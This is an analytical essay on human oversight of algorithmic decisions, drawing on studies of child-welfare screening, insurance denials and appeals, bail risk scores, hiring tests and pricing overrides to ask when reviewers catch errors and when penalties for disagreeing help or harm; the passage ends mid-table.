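When someone calls the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how they used it. (This is the evaluation that Ben Green cited as a case of staff catching a tool's errors.) A decision went like this:

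1. The call worker hears the allegation and can look up the family's records, such as earlier contact with child welfare or the courts.
2. Two models estimate, for each child, the chance of removal from the home and the chance of another call to the hotline. The software converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest.
3. If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the report a "mandatory screen-in." Despite the name, the worker can still screen it out if a supervisor approves.
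4. The worker decides whether to screen in the report.

After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been calculating some scores from wrong information. Some database queries returned zeros instead of counts, so a family's history could be missing from its score. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that most of the original ones were correct or close, but some were far off, and some reports had wrongly received or missed the mandatory label.

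The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It left out reports without a score and those where the worker had no choice, for example because the law requires an investigation of alleged sexual abuse.

| Reports after the launch | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Labeled mandatory | 66% |
| Labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
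| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels and 43 percent of the mistaken ones. The 34 percent includes the mistaken labels, so the gap in override rates between correct and mistaken labels must be wider than nine points. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high but outside the highest band. They screened in these reports about as often as reports with correct scores.

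### Did the workers notice the fault?

The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the software. A worker who ignored the score completely and relied on the call and the family's records would still screen in more of the families whose true risk was high, so she would appear to be correcting scores that were too low. The study does show that the workers' decisions depended on information besides the displayed score, which is the purpose of human review.

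Some evidence suggests that the workers took the tool into account. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after it, starting in the month the tool arrived. The screen-in rate for all reports stayed at around 45 percent.

But after the launch, reports that deserved the label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. If the score made no difference to these reports, it's hard to see how it could have caused the increase. Perhaps the launch led workers to look at the records more carefully, but the study can't test that.

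The workers may also have been wrong to disagree with the faulty scores. The recalculated score is what the model should have produced, which doesn't establish whether a child was in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when a social worker visited the family. Among the investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social worker opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but only 15 percent of the others. This is good evidence that the call workers had noticed real signs of danger, but it covers only the families they chose to investigate, because no one visited the rest.

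It probably helped that the county's workers could open the records the software had failed to read, and had time to inspect them. It probably also helped that they had learned the job before there was a score, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have revealed the fault, or it might have led workers to believe they didn't need to check the records themselves.

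Inattention therefore can't explain the Allegheny results, but some workers may still have kept quiet about doubts. They screened out a third of the reports labeled mandatory even though doing so required a supervisor's approval, so the rule didn't stop all disagreement. We don't know how many more they would have screened out without it, and records of decisions are a poor way to find out. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of a child welfare agency, argues that researchers need to observe such workplaces directly, because organizational pressure, short deadlines and limited resources shape how people decide with an algorithm.

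### Few appeals, many reversals

A successful appeal is evidence about a single decision, and it comes from someone other than the original reviewer. But a patient or claimant has to start the appeal, and few do. Members appealed only 0.2 percent of denials in 2021, according to an analysis by the health policy organization KFF cited in Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. The same article reports that the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges appeals overturned more than 90 percent of the denials attributed to nH Predict. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit.

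These two figures describe different sets of denials. The 0.2 percent isn't specific to UnitedHealth or to nursing care, and the 90 percent is an allegation about one algorithm. As an illustration, suppose both were true of an insurer that denied 100,000 claims. Patients would appeal 200 of the denials, the insurer would reverse 180 of those, and nobody would review the other 99,800 again.

Assuming that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the appeal figures are compatible with any error rate from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The insurer made 180 mistakes if all the denials that nobody appealed were right, and 99,980 if they were all wrong.

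To narrow the range, we would need to know how much likelier people are to appeal when the insurer has made a mistake. Each row of this table would produce the same 200 appeals and the same 180 reversals:

| Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
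| 1% | 18% | 0.02% |

A 90 percent reversal rate means that 90 percent of denials are wrong only if patients with a good case are no more likely to appeal than patients with a bad one, as the first row assumes. That seems improbable, since doctors will often tell patients whether they have a case. But the last row may underestimate the share of denials that are wrong, because it assumes that nearly one in five wrongly denied patients appeal, and many of them may be ill or may not know that they can.

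Reversals are also an imperfect measure of mistakes. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient sent new records, and the reviewer may have been right based on the original file. An upheld denial can also be wrong, as with Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, which an outside reviewer later found necessary. And because patients don't appeal approvals, appeal results leave out treatment that an insurer approved but should have questioned.

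Some systems have offered no appeal. Polish labor offices used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher in international law, the program put 2 percent in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, which collected statistics from 100 labor offices, recommended letting people appeal against their profile. If people can't appeal, the number of successful appeals will be zero however often the program is wrong.

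### Which records would settle it?

An organization could find out whether its reviewers are careful, inattentive or silenced by combining four kinds of records.

- **A random re-review of cases that nobody appealed.** A qualified person decides the cases again without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. This measures how often the final decisions are wrong, and it doesn't require many files. If the insurer in the example had someone review 400 of its 99,800 unappealed denials and found 40 mistakes, the error rate would be about 10 percent, with a margin of about three points either way. That would replace a range of 0.18 to 99.98 percent with one of roughly 7 to 13 percent. Including approvals in the sample would reveal mistakes in the other direction as well.
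- **Overrides by type of case.** Once re-reviews have shown where the model does badly, the organization can check whether reviewers override it more often there. If a length-of-stay forecast is wrong for 5 percent of knee patients and 30 percent of stroke patients, but nurses override 3 percent of both, they are missing most of the errors in stroke cases or letting them pass.
- **Time per decision, with agreements and overrides listed separately.** These records would show how much longer it takes to disagree, and whether reviewers had time to open the file. The organization should keep the time for every case, not just an average.
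- **Discipline and pay by agreement rate.** The useful comparison is between reviewers who are about equally accurate and have similar caseloads, but differ in how often they agree with the software. If those who disagree more receive more warnings or smaller raises, they are paying for disagreement, whatever the official policy is.

Outsiders seldom see this data unless reporters obtain internal documents, as at Cigna, or a court orders a company to hand over its records, as in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. When AlgorithmWatch wrote about RisCanvi, there was no public data on how well the current version performed.

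Allegheny County was more open, which is why researchers could study its faulty scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that such technical problems are not uncommon, but that organizations are rarely transparent about them.

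## Do penalties for disagreement change what reviewers decide?

The surest way to test whether a penalty keeps reviewers from voicing disagreement is to change the penalty and keep everything else the same. Researchers have come fairly close by making corrections more work, holding people accountable for their performance, and studying judges whose exposure to blame changed almost overnight. People's decisions often changed, though not always for the worse.

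### Typing in the right answer

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a penalty for overriding an AI. In the study, 2,784 online workers in the United States each saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures. Workers marked each figure correct or incorrect, and a randomly chosen half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

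The workers who had to type made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through, as expected if disagreeing takes more effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time spent. The paper's abstract stresses the missed errors, but the workers who had to type were no less accurate overall, with or without the adjustment.

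Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right. If workers accept a larger share of the wrong figures, accuracy can hold steady only if the share of right figures they reject falls by at least a third more than that increase. So the typing must have discouraged mistaken corrections more than good ones. Perhaps workers who suspected a figure and had to find the right one sometimes discovered that it was already on the screen. If so, the typing worked partly as a second check. Neither waiting for a supervisor's signature nor the threat of a warning would give a nurse that second look at the file.

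The burden of overriding was also tiny in this experiment. Typing a number takes a few seconds, the task was over after ten tables, and nobody's job was at stake. Beck and colleagues suspect that the burden would feel heavier in a longer task. Their result is good evidence that even a trivial burden changes what people decide, but we can't infer from it what 22 extra minutes would do.

Half the workers could also earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or the workers may already have been doing their best. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the accounting rules, and a reward for accuracy can't do much to help reviewers catch errors they don't recognize.

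Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their accuracy better than the typing or the bonus did. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, and the skeptics caught more of the AI's errors. Researchers can't randomly assign skepticism, so this is only a correlation. Still, it suggests another way an adherence target could do harm. An employer that dismisses the reviewers who disagree most may be left with those who trust the software most, even if the target never changes any individual's decisions.

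### Answerable for what?

People follow wrong advice from machines even when nobody penalizes them for disagreeing. In *Automation*, an early study for NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flying task, half of them with a computerized aid that gave them instructions. The aid was right 94 percent of the time, but on six occasions its recommendation conflicted with the instruments. These students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, yet they followed the aid on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

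The aid was much cruder than current software, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often a nurse would follow a modern forecast. But it shows why a study of penalties needs a comparison group. Without one, a researcher could blame a target for mistakes reviewers would have made anyway.

The same circle of researchers tested whether people would check the machine more carefully if they had to answer for their work. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) studied two groups of participants and, as its title indicates, reported that accountability helped. A thesis by Wilkins cites a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, made pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable during simulated flights,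 the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots may feel accountable for their flying regardless of what an experimenter tells them.

More recent results are also mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students tried to identify combat targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, though such a reminder is much milder than the risk of losing one's job.

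The effect of accountability on reviewers depends most on what they have to answer for. A nurse who must justify her decision to someone who cares whether it was right has a reason to read the file. But if a case manager must explain why her patients stayed longer than the forecast, she has a reason to shorten their stays, and reading the file won't help her do that. The successful accountability experiments aren't evidence that adherence targets make reviewers more careful, because these targets hold reviewers to the forecast rather than to a correct decision.

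### Who takes the blame in Kentucky?

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision on bail within a few minutes. The judge can require the defendant to post money before leaving jail or release the defendant without it. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In the version it used from March 2011, a checklist produced a score, and the officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

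On June 8, 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to test two explanations for why people follow recommendations. If a recommendation only informs judges about risk, this recommendation should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. If it also protects judges from blame, they should have become more lenient.

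In Albright's model, a judge worries about two kinds of cost. If she requires money, the defendant may be unable to pay and stay in jail. If she doesn't, the defendant may skip court or get arrested again, and people will say she made a mistake. Nobody can say that about a defendant who stays in jail, because nobody will ever know how he would have behaved. She therefore requires money if:

(chance he stays in jail) × (cost to her of jailing him) < (chance of misconduct if released) × (blame for releasing him)

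Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a defendant couldn't pay bail and a 20 percent chance that he would misbehave if released. The judge loses 1 point if he is jailed and 4 points if she is blamed for a bad release. Her expected loss is 0.5 points if she requires bail and 0.8 if she releases him without it, so she requires bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If he misbehaves, she can say that she followed the recommendation, so she loses only 2 points. Her expected loss from releasing him falls to 0.4, so she releases him, although she still thinks the risk is 20 percent.

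Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some of that increase might have come from judges who had not previously asked about it. In one of two checks on this, Albright looked at people on misdemeanor charges who had none of the checklist's risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low-risk, but release without money rose by about 15 points for them too.

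The other was to compare defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money, partly because the officer called them "moderate" and partly because fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The extra 6.2 points represent an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent rate for defendants who scored 14. Albright estimates that judges had been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases before the law. Adjusting for this leaves an effect of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line.

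This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without telling the decision-maker anything new. Its weakest part is the period before the law, which provides less than three months of data. It is weaker evidence that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. Judges also learned from the law what the legislature wanted, and they had to give a reason if they disagreed with the recommendation. Some may have followed it out of respect for the legislature or because agreeing had become the default. Albright claims only that the results are "consistent with" recommendations that reduce judges' liability.

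If blame is the explanation, it also applies to the nurse, because the choice depends only on how much riskier it is to disagree than to agree. Kentucky increased that difference by making agreement safer, and a penalty increases it by making disagreement riskier.

### Other signs that blame matters

Albright also gives examples of people who feared or suffered the consequences of departing from a recommendation. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist described how hard it would be to let a student go home after software rated the student high-risk. These anecdotes don't show how often fear of blame changes a decision, but they make the mechanism believable.

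McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), whose theory Albright discusses, suggest that a recommendation can change what people want as well as what they believe. For instance, a judge might feel worse about a mistake she made by going against advice than about the same mistake made by following it. A reviewer who feels this way would behave as if her employer punished wrong overrides more heavily than wrong agreements, even if it treated them alike. If the theory is right, the effect of penalties is harder to study, because removing the official penalty would not remove this feeling.

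Two other studies that Albright cites found that advice strongly influences officials. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. Judges' sentences tended to follow the incorrect recommendation, whereas Allegheny County's call workers often screened in families whose scores were wrongly low. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's predictions changed at the same time.

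Elections are closer to a penalty that is imposed and then lifted, because a judge who frees a defendant just before facing the voters has more to lose if the release goes badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a competitive partisan election, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterward. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement seems to have achieved little.

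The judges may not have been thinking about the algorithm. Voters punish judges for releasing someone who then commits a crime, whatever the software recommended, so a nervous judge might detain more people even without software. Another study cited by Albright found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The election result shows that pressure can increase agreement, but not that judges feared disagreement in particular.

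### Back to old habits

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, found that the effect of the state's recommendation faded. The 2011 law changed how judges set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and over time judges returned to their previous habits. The effect should have lasted if the recommendation had permanently lowered the risk of blame. As a result of the law, more defendants also failed to appear in court and more committed crimes before trial.

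These findings are compatible with Albright's. Albright measured whether judges required money for release, over a period that ended in June 2013. Stevenson also looked at who got out of jail, and a defendant who can pay gets out whether or not the judge requires money.

Even during Albright's period, judges overrode the recommendation in more than half of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The share of these defendants released without money rose by 15 points from 31 percent, to only about 46 percent. Judges could override the recommendation by saying two words on the telephone. Perhaps they followed it at first because it was new, then learned that nothing happened to those who ignored it. The available evidence can't confirm this, but a supervisor who reviews agreement rates every month would keep reminding reviewers that their agreement is being tracked, which Kentucky's law did not do.

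A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia found that judges also differed greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that there was little or no effect on incarceration rates overall. We can't assume the same of an insurer's nurses, who have much less independence than judges and can be dismissed more easily.

### Less time to think

Many of the reviewers in earlier sections complained about speed, but there is little experimental evidence on how it affects decisions. Beck and colleagues cite Rastogi and others (2022), who found that people follow an AI's suggestion more closely when they have little time to decide. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that a heavier mental load makes automation bias worse. Both findings suggest that a tight quota would increase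 agreement even if overriding took no longer than approving.

The greenhouse gas experiment also recorded how long people took. Time and accuracy were almost unrelated at first, but after adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that slower workers were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more right ones. The workers chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more careful people, and making a careless worker slow down might achieve nothing.

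To separate the errors that nurses miss from those they notice but have no time to correct, a researcher could give two groups the same files and deadline. One group could override a recommendation with a click, while the other would have to write a page. If the second group noticed as many errors as the first but corrected fewer, the writing requirement would explain the difference.

### The missing experiment

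None of these studies compared the mistakes of reviewers who were told their employer would judge them on how often they matched the software with the mistakes of reviewers who were told it wouldn't. The argument that such metrics lead to wrong decisions therefore relies on cases such as naviHealth's, theory, and experiments with related kinds of pressure. Together, these make it likely that a target with real consequences increases agreement. It is much less certain how many of the lost overrides would have been good ones, especially since Beck and colleagues found that a small hurdle prevented both good and bad overrides.

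An insurer could fairly easily test the effect of an adherence target by randomly assigning half its nurses to one and having independent reviewers blindly re-review a random sample of each group's files. Suppose nurses without a target correct 60 percent of wrong forecasts and nurses with one correct 50 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the insurer would need about 385 wrong forecasts in each group. If one forecast in ten is wrong, reviewers would have to re-review about 7,700 files across both groups, and somewhat more if decisions by the same nurse tend to be alike.

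Planting errors would reduce the work, because about 770 planted cases would be enough, or roughly eight for each of 100 nurses. However, these cases would show only the corrections that the target prevented. The insurer would still need ordinary files with correct forecasts to find out how many bad overrides the target also prevented.

A company that doesn't want to experiment on its staff could introduce a new target one office at a time, in random order, and compare those offices with the ones still waiting. The staff records that UnitedHealth has to produce in the Minnesota lawsuit may allow a rough comparison of naviHealth's case managers before and after naviHealth tightened its margin. But unless some case managers kept the old margin, it will be hard to separate the effect of the tighter margin from everything else that changed at the same time.

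## When is it right to discourage overrides?

An adherence target prevents good overrides as well as bad ones, so an employer can defend it by showing that most overrides are bad. Economists have found serious evidence for this. When hiring managers, bail judges and retail merchants overrode software, they did worse on average than the software would have.

### The case for consistency

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a court in a large mid-Atlantic city where the duty roster largely determined which judge heard a case. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, yet some released just over 70 percent of them and others more than 95 percent. Two men arrested on the same charge, with identical records, could get different outcomes because different judges were on duty, with one going home and the other staying in jail. Kahneman,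 Sibony and Sunstein, whom the paper cites, call this variation "noise," and it is unfair even if no judge is prejudiced.

Discretion can also hide prejudice and favoritism. In a survey of the same court, the less accurate judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) cites a study of elite professional firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important factors in who got hired. A manager who prefers a candidate because they both sail can say that the candidate was a good fit. If a formula is unfair, someone can find the fault and correct it for everyone at once.

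Finally, simple rules often predict better than experts, as the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s. The city's risk score just adds up points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, but it predicts misconduct almost as well as a sophisticated machine-learning model. People also tend to overrate their own insight. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that interviewers are often too confident in their ability to read candidates.

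If all this is true, letting reviewers override the rule without penalty brings back the faults it was meant to remove. Recommending the rule may not be enough, since Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits. A defender of consistency would therefore want overrides to be penalized.

### Hiring against the test

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. Turnover was high, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The test was useful, because workers stayed about a quarter longer after firms introduced it.

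Applicants were rated green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and a manager made an exception each time she hired someone ahead of a higher-rated applicant who went without a job. To compare managers fairly, the researchers divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number she could have made. If a manager has ten green and ten yellow applicants and hires four greens and one yellow, she makes six exceptions, one for each green she didn't hire. Hiring five yellows instead would have made 50 exceptions, because each yellow would have been hired ahead of ten greens. Her exception rate is therefore 6 out of 50, or 12 percent. The average in the study was 22 percent.

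Among 445 managers, those whose rate of exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Where firms recorded output per hour, these workers were no more productive. A manager may make many exceptions because she learns things in interviews that the test misses, or because she is biased or mistaken. If the first reason were the main one, managers who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed longer.

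Perhaps some managers had weak green applicants. To check, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be chance. When a manager had chosen a red first, the passed-over yellows stayed 12 percent longer than the reds, and the greens 14 percent longer.

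The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined an offer would appear to have made an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this was less likely. But the effect was modest, at about six days for a worker who would otherwise stay 99. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' impressions may be more valuable in complex jobs, and that limiting discretion could demoralize managers or hurt those who have useful information.

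### Judges against a points score

In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The software recommended detaining the riskiest 16 percent of defendants and releasing the rest. Judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

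The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a lenient judge may still predict well. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those 80 miss a court date or get arrested again. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's choices were worse than the algorithm's.

Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the duty roster assigned them much the same defendants as their colleagues. The researchers could therefore extend the trend across judges to the point where a judge releases everyone, and estimate how a whole group would have behaved.

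"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that bail judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offenses a year. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69 percent did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all.

How can a trained judge do worse than chance? The estimated misconduct rate if the court had released everybody was 14.7 percent, but among the defendants who actually got out it was 15.9 percent. If both figures are right, the 17 percent who stayed in jail would have misbehaved only about 9 percent of the time. On the whole, the court was detaining the safer people. (The 9 percent is very rough, because an error of one point in the 14.7 percent would move it by about six.)

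The study counted a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay his bail, so some of the apparent misjudgments may reflect who could pay rather than whom the judge considered dangerous. The less accurate judges did set money bail more often. A judge who ignores a defendant's finances when she sets bail is still making a mistake, but a rule against overriding the risk score might not be the best way to correct it.

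### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

A randomized experiment avoids most of these difficulties. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes one that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran with a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommended which products to remove from which stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in a random 15 percent of the affected stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

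The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They raised profits on products still in their growth stage but lowered them on products whose sales had leveled off or begun to decline. This makes sense because software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon need repairs. A ban on overrides would have increased the retailer's overall profits, despite reducing profits on new products.

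In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which overrides would be bad. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked, an algorithm sets most prices and category managers can choose a deeper discount. A manager may spot a fashion trend before the algorithm does. But she sets the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it.

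For each proposed discount, the company's software compared the profit margin it expected at the manager's price and at its own. In the first experiment, Zalando blocked a random selection of discounts from the half that looked worst. Prices rose by 30 percent, sales fell by 65 percent and profit rose by 237 percent. (Profit on heavily discounted clothes can be close to zero, so a modest gain in euros can be an enormous percentage.)

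The second experiment covered about 650,000 products, and this time Zalando blocked discounts whether they looked good or bad. Revenue on the affected products fell by 38 percent, with no clear change in profit. However, blocking the half of the discounts with higher predicted quality reduced profit. Zalando could therefore do better by screening its managers' overrides than by accepting or forbidding all of them.

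Zalando used its pricing software to evaluate overrides of the software's own prices, which would normally be suspect. An insurer that blocked a nurse's override whenever it disagreed with the forecasting model would block every override. Zalando's screening is credible because the company then counted what customers bought, and sales don't depend on the software's assessment.

### A bad average and a broken leg

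Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm, and the more accurate judges overrode it about as often as the others. So a penalty based on the number of overrides would have fallen about equally on both groups.

It would be better to restrict only the reviewers who override badly. The differences between judges did persist, with performance in the first half of their cases predicting performance in the second. But even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the researchers considered the estimates too imprecise to say reliably how good any particular judge was. Experience and a law degree didn't help to identify the good ones. Former police officers were less likely to be among them, but that is hardly enough to decide who may override. An insurer with a few hundred audited files per nurse would also have trouble identifying which nurses override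 well.

Angelova and colleagues cite similarly mixed evidence from medicine. Abaluck and others (2021) found that most departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

Meehl gave the standard example of an override that is plainly right. A formula predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, and it is usually correct about him. But anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula can't account for the injury because its inputs reasonably leave out something as rare as a broken leg.

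An employer that looks only at the average accuracy of overrides can lose the ones based on new information. Suppose nurses review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations about whether patients can go home, and 950 are right. Twenty of the patients have had a fall or an infection since the software made its recommendation, and for 16 of them the recommendation is now wrong. The nurses override all 20. They also override 60 others on a hunch, correcting ten errors and introducing 50.

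| Rule | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any override allowed | 80 | 26 | 54 | 92.2% |
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Overrides only for new facts | 20 | 16 | 4 | 96.2% |

A manager who sees that two-thirds of overrides are wrong may ban them all, and accuracy will rise. The manager will then have no reason to suspect that banning only the overrides based on hunches would have raised it more.

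In theory, a small penalty could produce the third row without any special rule. A nurse who has to be 70 percent sure before overriding will stop overriding on hunches but still override for a fall, because she is surest about the fall. This is probably the best argument for a small penalty. But it fails if she is as sure of her hunches as of the facts, or if the penalty leads her to stop opening files, because then she won't find out about the fall. An adherence target that allows ten overrides also doesn't allow enough for 20 patients, however sure she is. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* suggests, based on judges' pre-election decisions, that pressure doesn't reliably remove the bad overrides either.

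Some errors take no special insight to catch. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes a textbook that pricing software offered for $23 million and thousands of other products that went on sale for a penny. A shop assistant much worse than the software at setting prices could have stopped both errors.

However, a fact isn't a good reason to override just because the model lacks it. The less accurate judges also used information that the algorithm ignored, but they gave too much weight to some of it, such as an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. The more accurate judges said they paid attention to mental health, substance abuse and money. An employer who exempts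 overrides based on new facts therefore has to check which kinds of facts lead to better decisions.

### What an employer should know first

A penalty is easiest to defend when the employer has measured how accurate the model is, and how accurate reviewers are when they override it, on the kind of case the penalty will cover. The car parts retailer could justify a penalty for mature products but not for new ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the same target helped a reviewer who overrode at random and hurt a skilled one, so the model's error rate alone isn't enough to justify a penalty.

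The measurement also has to come from outcomes that neither the model nor the reviewer determined, which can be hard to get in lending. Suppose a bank recommends approving everyone with a credit score above 650, and its staff can override this by refusing someone above the line or lending to someone below it. The bank learns whether an applicant repays only if the staff lend. A high number of overrides could mean that the staff are careless or that the score is out of date, but repayment records can test only the overrides that led to loans. To check the refusals, the bank would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants its staff wanted to refuse.

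Whether it is right to discourage overrides also depends on how success is measured. Columbia Business School describes research on a large auto lender whose local salespeople could depart from the prices headquarters recommended. Their discretion raised profits by about 10 percent, which is good evidence that they knew something headquarters didn't. But the increase in profit doesn't show whether two borrowers with the same credit record paid the same rate, which a defender of consistency would want to know.

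Reviewers also need a way to act on new facts without being penalized. In the bail court, pretrial services officers could recommend departing from the algorithm in specific situations if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. One-sided use of an exemption may be justified, but someone should check whether reviewers are overlooking facts that point the other way.

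Finally, it matters whether a mistake can be undone. If the software wrongly removes a car part from a store, the retailer loses some sales and can put the part back. A firm that rejects a good applicant loses little, but the applicant loses a job and probably never learns why. A man who spends a month in jail because of a wrong score can't get the month back, even if the score is right more often than the judge. When errors are this serious, an employer needs much better evidence before it discourages the person who might catch them.

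naviHealth's 1 percent target fails on nearly every count. The company had published no study of its forecasts' accuracy, its own decisions helped determine how long patients stayed, and former employees said that even justified extra days could count against them. And a patient who goes home before he can climb the stairs may fall on them before his appeal succeeds.

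## Which incentive designs leave a reviewer free to disagree, and have they been tried?

An insurer that drops its adherence target still has to notice when a nurse approves everything without reading it. Dropping the target removes one reason for her to agree with the software, but it doesn't give her a reason to open the file. Researchers have tested a bonus that might, and airports have long inserted fake threats into X-ray images to keep their staff alert. Most other designs have much less evidence behind them.

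### Paying people to work it out themselves

Holstein and colleagues gave each of 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph came with an AI's answer and a rough indication of the AI's confidence. Participants could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves, which hid the answer and brought up a grid of the 16 categories. The researchers paid three groups of 60 under different schemes, each with a maximum of £1.80.

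| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
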